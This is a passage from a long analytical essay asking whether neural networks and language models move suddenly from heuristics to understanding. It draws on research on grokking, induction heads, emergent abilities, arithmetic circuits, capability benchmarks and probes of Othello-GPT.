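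A late jump on a graph is therefore weak evidence that a network has begun to understand something. But this doesn't make the change in modular addition an artefact too. In Levi and colleagues' model, the error on new inputs falls throughout training, whereas in Power and colleagues' division run, the loss on unseen pairs rose for a long time before falling. The best evidence that networks change how they add comes from their weights and from what happens when researchers delete particular frequencies.

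### Sudden learning with unlimited data

Barak and colleagues' networks improved suddenly even though they received new examples at every step and so had nothing to memorize. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found the same sudden improvement on a task that includes modular addition. They trained a small transformer to read a sequence of 16 numbers, each between 1 and 16, copy the first number, and then give the sum mod 17 of each pair of neighbours. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences, and the network trained on 256 new ones at each step. Its loss stayed almost flat for a while and then dropped abruptly.

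During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat a single number in the remaining places, while its attention gradually shifted to the right pairs of inputs. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to those inputs by ten from the start, the network learned sooner, and when they reduced it, the plateau lasted longer. A network that started with fully trained attention settings had no significant plateau. Starting with other fully trained components, including the layers that process the information attention has collected, didn't help in the same way.

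The sudden improvement therefore depended mainly on finding which numbers to add. There are only 256 possible pairs, and the network saw all of them many times, so it could have memorized their sums. Its performance on a task involving addition could have jumped even if it had no general method of adding.

*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar drop in loss when a transformer learns to fill in missing matrix entries, again with new examples at every step. This fits Nanda and colleagues' description of grokking as a sudden change combined with limited data and a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay.

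### A closer test case

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a network first finds an approximate method that works on new inputs and later replaces it. Each training sequence comes from a Markov chain, which chooses each symbol at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous symbol. These probabilities are themselves chosen at random for each sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the sequence.

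Suppose a chain has two symbols, A and B. After an A, the next symbol is B 90% of the time, and after a B it is B 40% of the time. Over a long sequence, 60% of the symbols are B. A network could predict the next symbol in three ways:

| Method | Predicted chance of B after A | Predicted chance of B after B | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all symbols as equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |
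| Count single symbols | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Count pairs of symbols | 90% | 40% | 72% |

Edelman and colleagues' two-layer transformer used these methods in this order. Its loss dropped quickly as it began counting single symbols, fell only slightly for a long time, and then dropped quickly again as it switched to counting pairs. To count pairs, the first layer finds which symbol came before each position, and the second finds earlier positions where that preceding symbol matches the current one and counts the symbols at those positions. A one-layer network never showed the second drop.

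Learning to count single symbols may have delayed learning to count pairs. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where counting single symbols is useless, the networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of chain.

This example is much closer to the proposal than modular addition is, because the network has a heuristic that partly generalizes and then abruptly adopts a different method. But the switch to counting pairs is the last change only because the sequences contain nothing else to learn. When each symbol depended on the two before it, a transformer went through four stages and ended up counting groups of three.

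It is less clear that counting pairs amounts to understanding. It is a statistical method, just as counting single symbols is. With k possible symbols, the network's ideal estimate of the probability that j follows i is

(c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k),

where N_i is the number of times some symbol has followed i in the sequence so far, and c_ij is the number of times that symbol was j. If B has followed A in eight cases out of nine, the estimate is 9/11, or about 82%. Yet this is also the right method, because a Markov chain consists of nothing but probabilities for pairs of symbols. By Freeborn's conditions, the network understands each chain to some degree, since it builds a model of the chain and uses it to make predictions.

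A person who understood Markov chains could also explain why pairs are enough and notice when they are not. Edelman and colleagues' results don't show that the network can do either. We would also expect understanding to carry over to chains with unusual probabilities, but *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues didn't explore how robust their networks were to such a change. Networks trained on other chains did succeed on the original ones, which is some evidence of robustness, but only for a few kinds of chain.

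The network therefore moves from incomplete statistics to the right statistics, even though its method changes in kind. The later stage is also understanding in Freeborn's thin sense, so the proposal's contrast between statistical methods and understanding doesn't describe this change well.

### Which claims modular addition can test

Modular addition is a good test of whether a network can change how it reaches its answers, because one well-studied case is enough to show that this is possible. The change in this case, however, is from memorization to a rule, not from heuristics to a rule. Modular addition is also a good test of whether researchers can detect such a change, because they can check the network's answers on unseen pairs against the mechanism in its weights. But they knew the rule in advance, and Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define their progress measures,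 so their success doesn't show that anyone could recognize a new method in a subject where nobody knows what to look for.

Modular addition is less useful for testing whether the change is sharp. Performance on the task can improve quickly, but the delay before it improves depends on the amount of data, the weight decay and the network's design. The task also has hardly any intermediate methods, so the speed of the change is weak evidence about tasks that have many.

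Modular addition can't test whether the change is general and final. A network that only adds has no other abilities that could change at the same time, and once all its answers are right, we can't detect a later change of method from its accuracy. A better experiment would train one network on several unrelated tasks, such as modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and predicting Markov chains. Addition and subtraction would be a poor combination because both can use the same circles, which alone might make them improve together. If the threshold view is right, the network should replace its approximate methods in all the tasks at about the same time, even when the amount of data for each task varies. On the graded view, changing the amount of data for one task should mainly shift when the network masters that task.

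## Sudden and gradual changes in language models

Training a language model is close to the experiment just described, because a single network learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else from the same text. Researchers can therefore check whether these abilities improve together, as the threshold view predicts, or one at a time.

### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change in language models comes very early in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers as they learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. A model that uses earlier text well should predict the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues used the gap in loss between the two to measure in-context learning, the ability to learn from the passage itself without any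 change to the weights.

The gap was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). The final gap was about the same in small and large models.

Induction heads formed during the same period. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after a later "Mrs". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second attends to a place where that record matches the current token and copies the token there. Networks that learn to count pairs of symbols in a Markov chain use a similar circuit.

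The method works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model isn't just recalling common phrases. It is still a heuristic, since what followed a word last time doesn't always follow it again. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the change made models better at completing "the Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

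One-layer models can't combine two heads in this way, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training and didn't remove any heads, so another mechanism that depends on combining layers might have formed at the same time.

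This change was broad enough to cause a visible bump in the total loss, while most individual abilities are far too small to do so. But it was over when the large models had completed only 1–2% of their training, so it can't be the last change. It also took as long as all the training before it, so it was less sudden than it looks when compared with the full training run.

Smaller experiments show more of what happens during the jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers' loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed, bringing accuracy to 99.99%. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had been improving the predictions on their own. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the circuit had replaced a weaker method. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*,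 Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that changes along three directions in the space of possible weights account for the circuit's appearance in a simplified task. The training time before the circuit appears grows with the square of the passage length, so the timing of an abrupt change can be predictable.

### Grammar and the first words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, learns English grammar. They trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with three different random starts. They tracked whether some attention heads linked each word to its grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. They also tracked how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair that differed only slightly, where guessing would give 50%.

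The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention appeared at the start of this fall, almost entirely in one short burst, and scores on sentence pairs began to rise sharply soon afterwards. The single drop in the loss therefore included two successive changes. Both were still abrupt on measures with no pass/fail threshold.

To find out whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues penalized or rewarded grammatical attention during training. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

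| Grammatical attention | Loss | Sentence pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

The paper's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that grammatical attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The model penalized for this attention still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. It had learned another method, which brought its own sudden improvement at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty after a long period no longer produced the burst of grammatical attention, so the two methods seem to compete. A network can thus change abruptly by learning either method, depending on which is established first.

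By several measures, the network also became more complex between the two changes, before its complexity began to fall. If it had replaced a long list with a short rule, we would have expected its complexity only to fall. Even after both changes, it chose the wrong sentence about a quarter of the time.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a sudden change at a still more basic level. The model had 3.6 million weights and was trained on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare to write one character at a time. In five runs, the average length of the correct words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters at around epochs 230–250. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you", and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The training and validation loss curves stayed smooth. Because several measures changed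 together, the paper argues that the network had really reorganized itself.

Those measures are less independent than they seem, because a word is correct only if every letter is. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of getting a one-letter word right rises 1.6-fold, but the chance for a three-letter word rises about fourfold, from 0.125 to 0.512. Average word length can therefore rise quickly while letter prediction improves smoothly.

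The paper's main statistic has a similar problem. It is the variance of the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words, divided by the mean. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, this ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises, the first ratio falls from near 1 and the second rises towards 1. The paper treats this "flip" as a sign of reorganization, but it would happen even if q rose slowly. This calculation doesn't explain a brief reversal around the transition, but the study didn't examine the network's internals for a change that could.

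### Combining two facts

A language model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to say when Barack's wife was born unless it writes out the intermediate step. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether much longer training would fix this. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, 40,000 facts in all, and trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 from scratch. The training data included all the facts, along with two-step conclusions drawn from 38,000 of them, about 7.2 conclusions per fact. It included no conclusions that involved the other 2,000 facts.

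After 14,000 steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training examples, but its accuracy on new conclusions from the 38,000 facts had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these conclusions right. It still scored zero on conclusions from the 2,000 reserved facts after 2 million steps.

In a second task, the network learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare them, for example by saying which of two entities was younger. It again generalized only after very long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

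The difference comes from the network's circuits. To compare two ages, the network looks up both at the same time in its lower layers and compares them in its upper layers. To find the birth year of Barack's wife, it must first identify Michelle in its lower layers and then look up her birth year in its upper layers. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, which they learn only if the fact was the second step in a training example. So the network learns a general procedure for combining facts in sequence, but can use it only when the second fact is stored in the upper layers.

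Long training was necessary only because the data contained few conclusions per fact. A network that memorizes has to store each fact and all its conclusions, which comes to 8.2 items per fact when each fact has 7.2 conclusions. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. When Wang and colleagues supplied 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities without changing the ratio of conclusions to facts did not have this effect. The connection from the intermediate entity to the answer also strengthened gradually during the delay, much as the general method does in modular addition.

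He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the two-step task with transformers that use the same weights in successive layers, so both steps can draw on one store of facts. These networks did learn to use the reserved facts. They had fitted the training data by about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, they began to identify the intermediate entity reliably, but they did not use it consistently until about 1 million.

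The networks had already used the same method for ordinary facts early in training. He and colleagues therefore conclude that the late rise came from applying an existing method to more facts, not from learning a new way of reasoning. When they included each reserved fact in both positions in the training examples, networks learned the same method within 300,000 steps. When they included it only in the second position, accuracy still rose late and looked like ordinary grokking, but the networks weren't finding the intermediate entity before reaching the answer.

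Finally, they taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact immediately as the first step, but they couldn't use one as the second step, even when they had correctly identified the intermediate entity. Someone who understands what "his wife's birth year" means doesn't need extra practice for each new birth year. These experiments cover only one kind of architecture and invented facts. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes work by Abramov and colleagues that produced similar late generalization with real-world facts, after the researchers had enlarged the set.

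### Abilities that appear in larger models

The changes described so far take place within one training run, but the best-known claims of sudden change compare finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists 137 examples. In one case that Berti and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The general loss fell smoothly over the same range.

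*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
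|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. A short test exaggerates the effect further. At q = 0.5, a model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

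The same reasoning applies to the addition scores. If each answer consisted of three equally difficult digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Whole-answer accuracy rose by 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 19 points per doubling between the last two, so progress appears to accelerate. The estimated digit accuracy rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, which is a slight slowdown.

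Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same when they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of tokens that would need to change to correct each one. The scores then improved smoothly with model size. The researchers also produced artificial "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, which shows that a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in ability.

Some replies concern partial credit. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724, it is only one digit away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models unscramble words. The partial-credit score rose steadily in small models and then levelled off, even though the share of fully correct answers jumped late. Partial-credit scores also differed little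 between easy and hard questions. A score can therefore rise smoothly because it measures something other than the ability in question.

The multiplication in the table also assumes that every token matters equally and that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes both assumptions. It cites a measurement in which performance on 9% of tokens was decisive for predicting how well models did on tasks, while performance on the rest was almost irrelevant. If one token in a ten-token answer is hard and the other nine are trivial, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting the hard one right, so a jump in the score would reflect a real jump in the model's ability to predict that token.

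Multiple-choice tests avoid the multiplication problem because the answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on exam questions in English and Chinese. The probability the models gave to the right letter hardly rose until their general loss fell below a certain level, and then it climbed gradually rather than all at once. The climb began at similar losses in models of different sizes, so how much a model has learned seems to matter more than how large it is.

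Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, offer an explanation that partly supports both views. They trained 200–250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. Suppose that share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might well see failure, failure, success, success, success, and conclude that a sharp threshold lies at the third size. The difference between its failed and successful models would be real, but the apparent threshold would be partly due to chance.

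Improvement looks even smoother in large surveys of finished models. In another study from the same survey, Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of them. Pooling so many designs could hide jumps, because one family of models might improve suddenly at 5 billion weights and another at 20 billion. More usefully, they found that mathematical reasoning varied fairly independently of general reasoning and sometimes fell as the other rose, which would be surprising if one underlying change had improved both.

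Even a real threshold may mark the start of memorization rather than understanding. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the models began to memorize the biographies, and the change remained sharp when measured by loss.

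Many separate abilities could still improve suddenly for a shared reason, which would be closer to the threshold view. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested 22 tasks and found that almost all apparent emergent abilities vanished when the prompt contained no worked examples. They concluded that the models had become better at learning from examples in the prompt. That is a fairly general ability, and induction heads probably contribute to it. But the models they tested are now very old, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion applies to later ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

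### How language models do arithmetic

Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer depends on whether the network has acquired a simpler internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour, which an accuracy curve alone can't show. Researchers have looked hardest for such a mechanism in arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons that matter most when a language model does a calculation. Many respond to a simple pattern, such as a result that lies in a certain range or contains certain digits, and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron in a late layer, for instance, gives its largest boosts to "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classified it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6. No single neuron works out the answer, but the right answer gets the highest total score because it fits more of the patterns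 than any other. This kind of mechanism already produced most of the correct answers early in training, so there was no sign of a later switch from heuristics to an algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more orderly mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent a number with a straight line and several circles, on which the number's position repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models appear to add two numbers by turning these circles, much like the clock algorithm for modular addition.

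For 47 + 35 = 82, each candidate answer can be scored by adding the cosines of its angular distance from 82 on each circle. The right answer scores 4. The answer 83 scores only 1.1 because it is on the opposite side of the circle with period 2 and well away from 82 on two others. The answers 72 and 92 score 3.8 because they match 82 on every circle except the largest. The answer 182 also scores 4, so the model needs the straight line to tell it apart from 82. If the models work this way, many of their wrong answers should be off by exactly ten.

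The two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds when the result is near one point on the circle with period 100 would look like a detector of results from, say, 75 to 90. One tuned to the circle with period 10 would look like a detector of last digits. This is similar to the argument that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. But we would still expect different mistakes from each. Separate detectors could fail at particular numbers, while a set of circles should fail in the same regular way everywhere.

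A collection of heuristics can also produce a sudden jump in accuracy without the model acquiring a different kind of mechanism. Suppose one heuristic narrows a sum down to ten consecutive numbers and the model guesses among them. It will be right 10% of the time. If the model then acquires a second heuristic, no more sophisticated than the first, that finds the last digit, only one candidate remains and accuracy rises to 100%.

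Neither mechanism is the column-by-column method taught in school, which can add numbers of any length. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers below 100, and a circle that repeats every 100 steps doesn't by itself explain how to add twenty-digit numbers. A model that writes out its working can also use the school method, so its best performance may depend on the written procedure as much as on its internal circuits.

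### From one generation of models to the next

The organisation METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

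A model's horizon can double steadily without any change in its method. Suppose a task consists of n steps and the model has a small probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each one. It completes half its tasks when (1 − ε)ⁿ = 1/2, which gives n ≈ 0.69/ε. At an error rate of 1%, the model can manage about 69 steps, and at 0.5% about 138. Each halving of the error rate would therefore double the horizon.

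The final change that the threshold view describes should bend this trend. A model that had stopped making a whole class of errors, or could now notice and repair them, should suddenly be able to complete much longer tasks. METR's trend has shown no such bend so far. But the horizon is an average over many tasks, so jumps on particular tasks could cancel out, and the trend could still break in the future.

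ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the puzzles at launch, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz that month.

The puzzles require players to find unfamiliar rules, so they are closer than a software test to what defenders of a threshold have in mind. But the scores come from separate models, so they can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly in any one network. The scores also depend on the set-up used to test the network. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when ARC Prize tested it with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which raised its score by 30 points without further training.

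At METR's rate of doubling, horizons would have grown about fivefold between March and November 2026, while the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to more than 70%. If the ARC-AGI-3 scores had risen because models crossed a general threshold, we would expect horizons to have risen sharply too. A large gain on one kind of task alongside steady progress on another fits the graded view better, though developers may also have worked on ARC-AGI-3 in particular. Testing closely spaced snapshots from a single training run on both kinds of task would separate these explanations, because a general change should raise both scores at the same point in training.

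## Which evidence could tell understanding from pattern-matching

Snapshots from a single training run could show when a model's scores rise, but not whether it has come to understand something or has only learned better patterns. To find out, we need tests that would give different results in the two cases.

### Questions outside the training range

A rule often works far from the examples it was learned from, while an approximation may work only near them. Freeborn describes a common type of network that computes a function made of straight pieces joined at their edges. Suppose such a network learns to square numbers from examples between −10 and 10, and its pieces meet at the whole numbers, where its answers are exactly right. Its error within that range is never more than 0.25. Beyond 10, the last piece continues in a straight line, so the network gives 290 for the square of 20 instead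 of 400.

If the threshold view is right, a network past the final change should succeed on such questions in every subject it knows. If the graded view is right, it should succeed only where it has learned a rule. Searle could accept either result, because the rule book in his Chinese room could include a rule for squaring.

Failure can have causes unrelated to understanding. A transformer that adds mod 113 perfectly has no way to receive a 114th number, and people who know how to multiply still make mistakes when multiplying long numbers in their heads. A language model's success is also hard to interpret, because a question that looks new may closely resemble something in its vast training text. We also can't infer memorization from a network's size. Freeborn describes experiments in which networks that generalized well from real labels could also fit random ones, so a network that can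 memorize doesn't necessarily rely on memorization.

### Consistent answers

If a model understands why an answer is right, it should give the same answer when someone rewords the question or changes an irrelevant detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

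Random errors alone would cause part of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The drop to 85.8% therefore doesn't show that the models depend on the wording. Comparing repeated tries at one variant with tries at different variants would be more revealing. A model that always fails one variant and always passes the other three is probably using a heuristic that the changed detail disrupts, whereas one that occasionally fails each variant may have the right method but apply it unreliably.

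The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Many of the errors may have little to do with reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. On a different set of visual tasks, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 41% to failing to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a past event. Only 5% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

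According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. If the threshold view were right, we would expect failures to disappear from all 20 categories together. The remaining errors are concentrated in vision, which fits the graded view better, although a defender of the threshold view could reply that a model that perceives images poorly may still understand what it does perceive.

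Other tests change one thing at a time. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that GPT-4o predicted people's actions well in one setting but much worse in another with the same logical structure. A model with an unusual but coherent theory of human behaviour could have passed, because the test didn't use human answers as its standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. It also reports that the accuracy of reasoning models still depends on how probable the text of the right answer is. A model that reliably followed a rule should do equally well whether the rule leads to a common phrase or a rare one.

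### Explaining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a language model that can explain a concept can also use it, as teachers often assume of students. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that models may misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. People who misunderstand haikus might think that the lines have five, eight and five syllables, or that any three short lines will do. A single question about the syllable pattern would reveal either mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. But a model might state the 5-7-5 pattern correctly and then classify poems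 by whether they mention a season. People don't make this mistake, so a test designed for them wouldn't check for it. Their term for this false appearance of understanding is potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 27.5% of examples, while guessing would misclassify 50%. It also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

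A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. The lack of a comparison group is a serious gap, because people may also fail many of these tasks, as they do with everyday reasoning problems. The post also halves all the published error rates, to undo a scaling that set the error rate for random guessing to 1. But Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the classification rate this way, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is too low.

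The post is more positive about a second test, in which a model produces an example of a concept and later judges whether the example fits. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. This test needs no answer key, but a model can be consistent and wrong, just as someone who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will approve of their own incorrect haikus.

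These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The gap also has more than one possible cause. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recognized what people in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Researchers could close much of this kind of gap in several families of models without changing any weights, so the models already had part of the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. A sudden rise in scores on applied questions could also come from better use of old knowledge, without any new understanding.

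### Proofs of open problems

A model that proves an open problem can't be copying a stored proof, because none exists. One example is the 2026 AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues mention two others: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such checks also rule out arguments that merely sound convincing.

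A finished proof could have come from a search through combinations of known techniques. Suppose a proof has 20 key steps, and a system proposes whole proofs until one passes. If it picks the right step 10% of the time, it will need about 10²⁰ attempts. At 50% it will need about a million, and at 90% about eight. If a checker can confirm each step separately, even the 10% system will need only about 200 proposals. We can infer little about the system's grasp of the problem from a finished proof unless we also know how many attempts it made and how much help it had.

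A system that finds a proof through search and recombination may still understand it. Kepler tried other curves for the orbit of Mars before he settled on an ellipse. We could learn more by asking the system what happens when one assumption of the theorem is removed, or by giving it a related problem where the same idea works but the same steps don't. A system that understands how the steps of its proof connect should be able to adapt the proof.

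Proofs are stronger evidence against the claim that networks only store data than for a general threshold. On the graded view, a model could excel at mathematics and still miscount coffee mugs, and Kelly and colleagues describe this kind of unevenness in current models. Searle could point out that a proof checker also follows every step, and nobody thinks it understands the theorem.

### Looking for a board inside Othello-GPT

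A network's answers alone can't show how it reached them, so researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on about 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. They trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it couldn't have been relying on memorized games.

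Li and colleagues then tried to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, was right at most 80% of the time. A more flexible probe was right 98.3% of the time in the best layer, but it was also right about 74% of the time on an untrained network. A probe's accuracy means little without this kind of comparison, because a probe with enough adjustable parts can learn the answer by itself or fit random activity.

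Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect the wrong fact. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black, and a linear probe for ownership was about 99% accurate. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't combine two facts in this way. So a failed probe shows only that the network doesn't store the information in the form the researchers expected, and the information may still be present in another form.

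A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models could form a representation of a new structure described in their prompt and still struggle to use it in a task. Leading reasoning models did better, but not perfectly.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information it encodes by changing that information. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activity as if one disc had changed colour, and its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Wrong predictions, judged against the new board, fell from an average of about 2.6 to about 0.1, and the method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* also requires specificity. A pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent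 bridges or famous landmarks in general, unless only that bridge produces its strongest activity.

The intervention shows that the network uses something like a board, but not that it updates the board by a general rule. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network relies on many small rules, each for a particular move and arrangement of nearby discs. Enough such rules could cover nearly every position. The network might then have a unified representation of the board but compute it with many separate rules. Someone who holds the graded view can easily accept this combination, but a defender of the threshold view would have to say which part matters for understanding.

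Bender and Koller could also accept the result. The move lists show how the squares are related, but they fit four labellings of the board, because reflecting the board across either diagonal or rotating it by 180 degrees leaves the game unchanged. The lists also contain nothing that connects the symbols to a physical board.

### Orbits without forces

Interventions usually test whether a network uses a representation for the task it trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would use its representation for a new task. They trained networks further on small, artificial datasets and examined what the networks inferred about cases outside those datasets.

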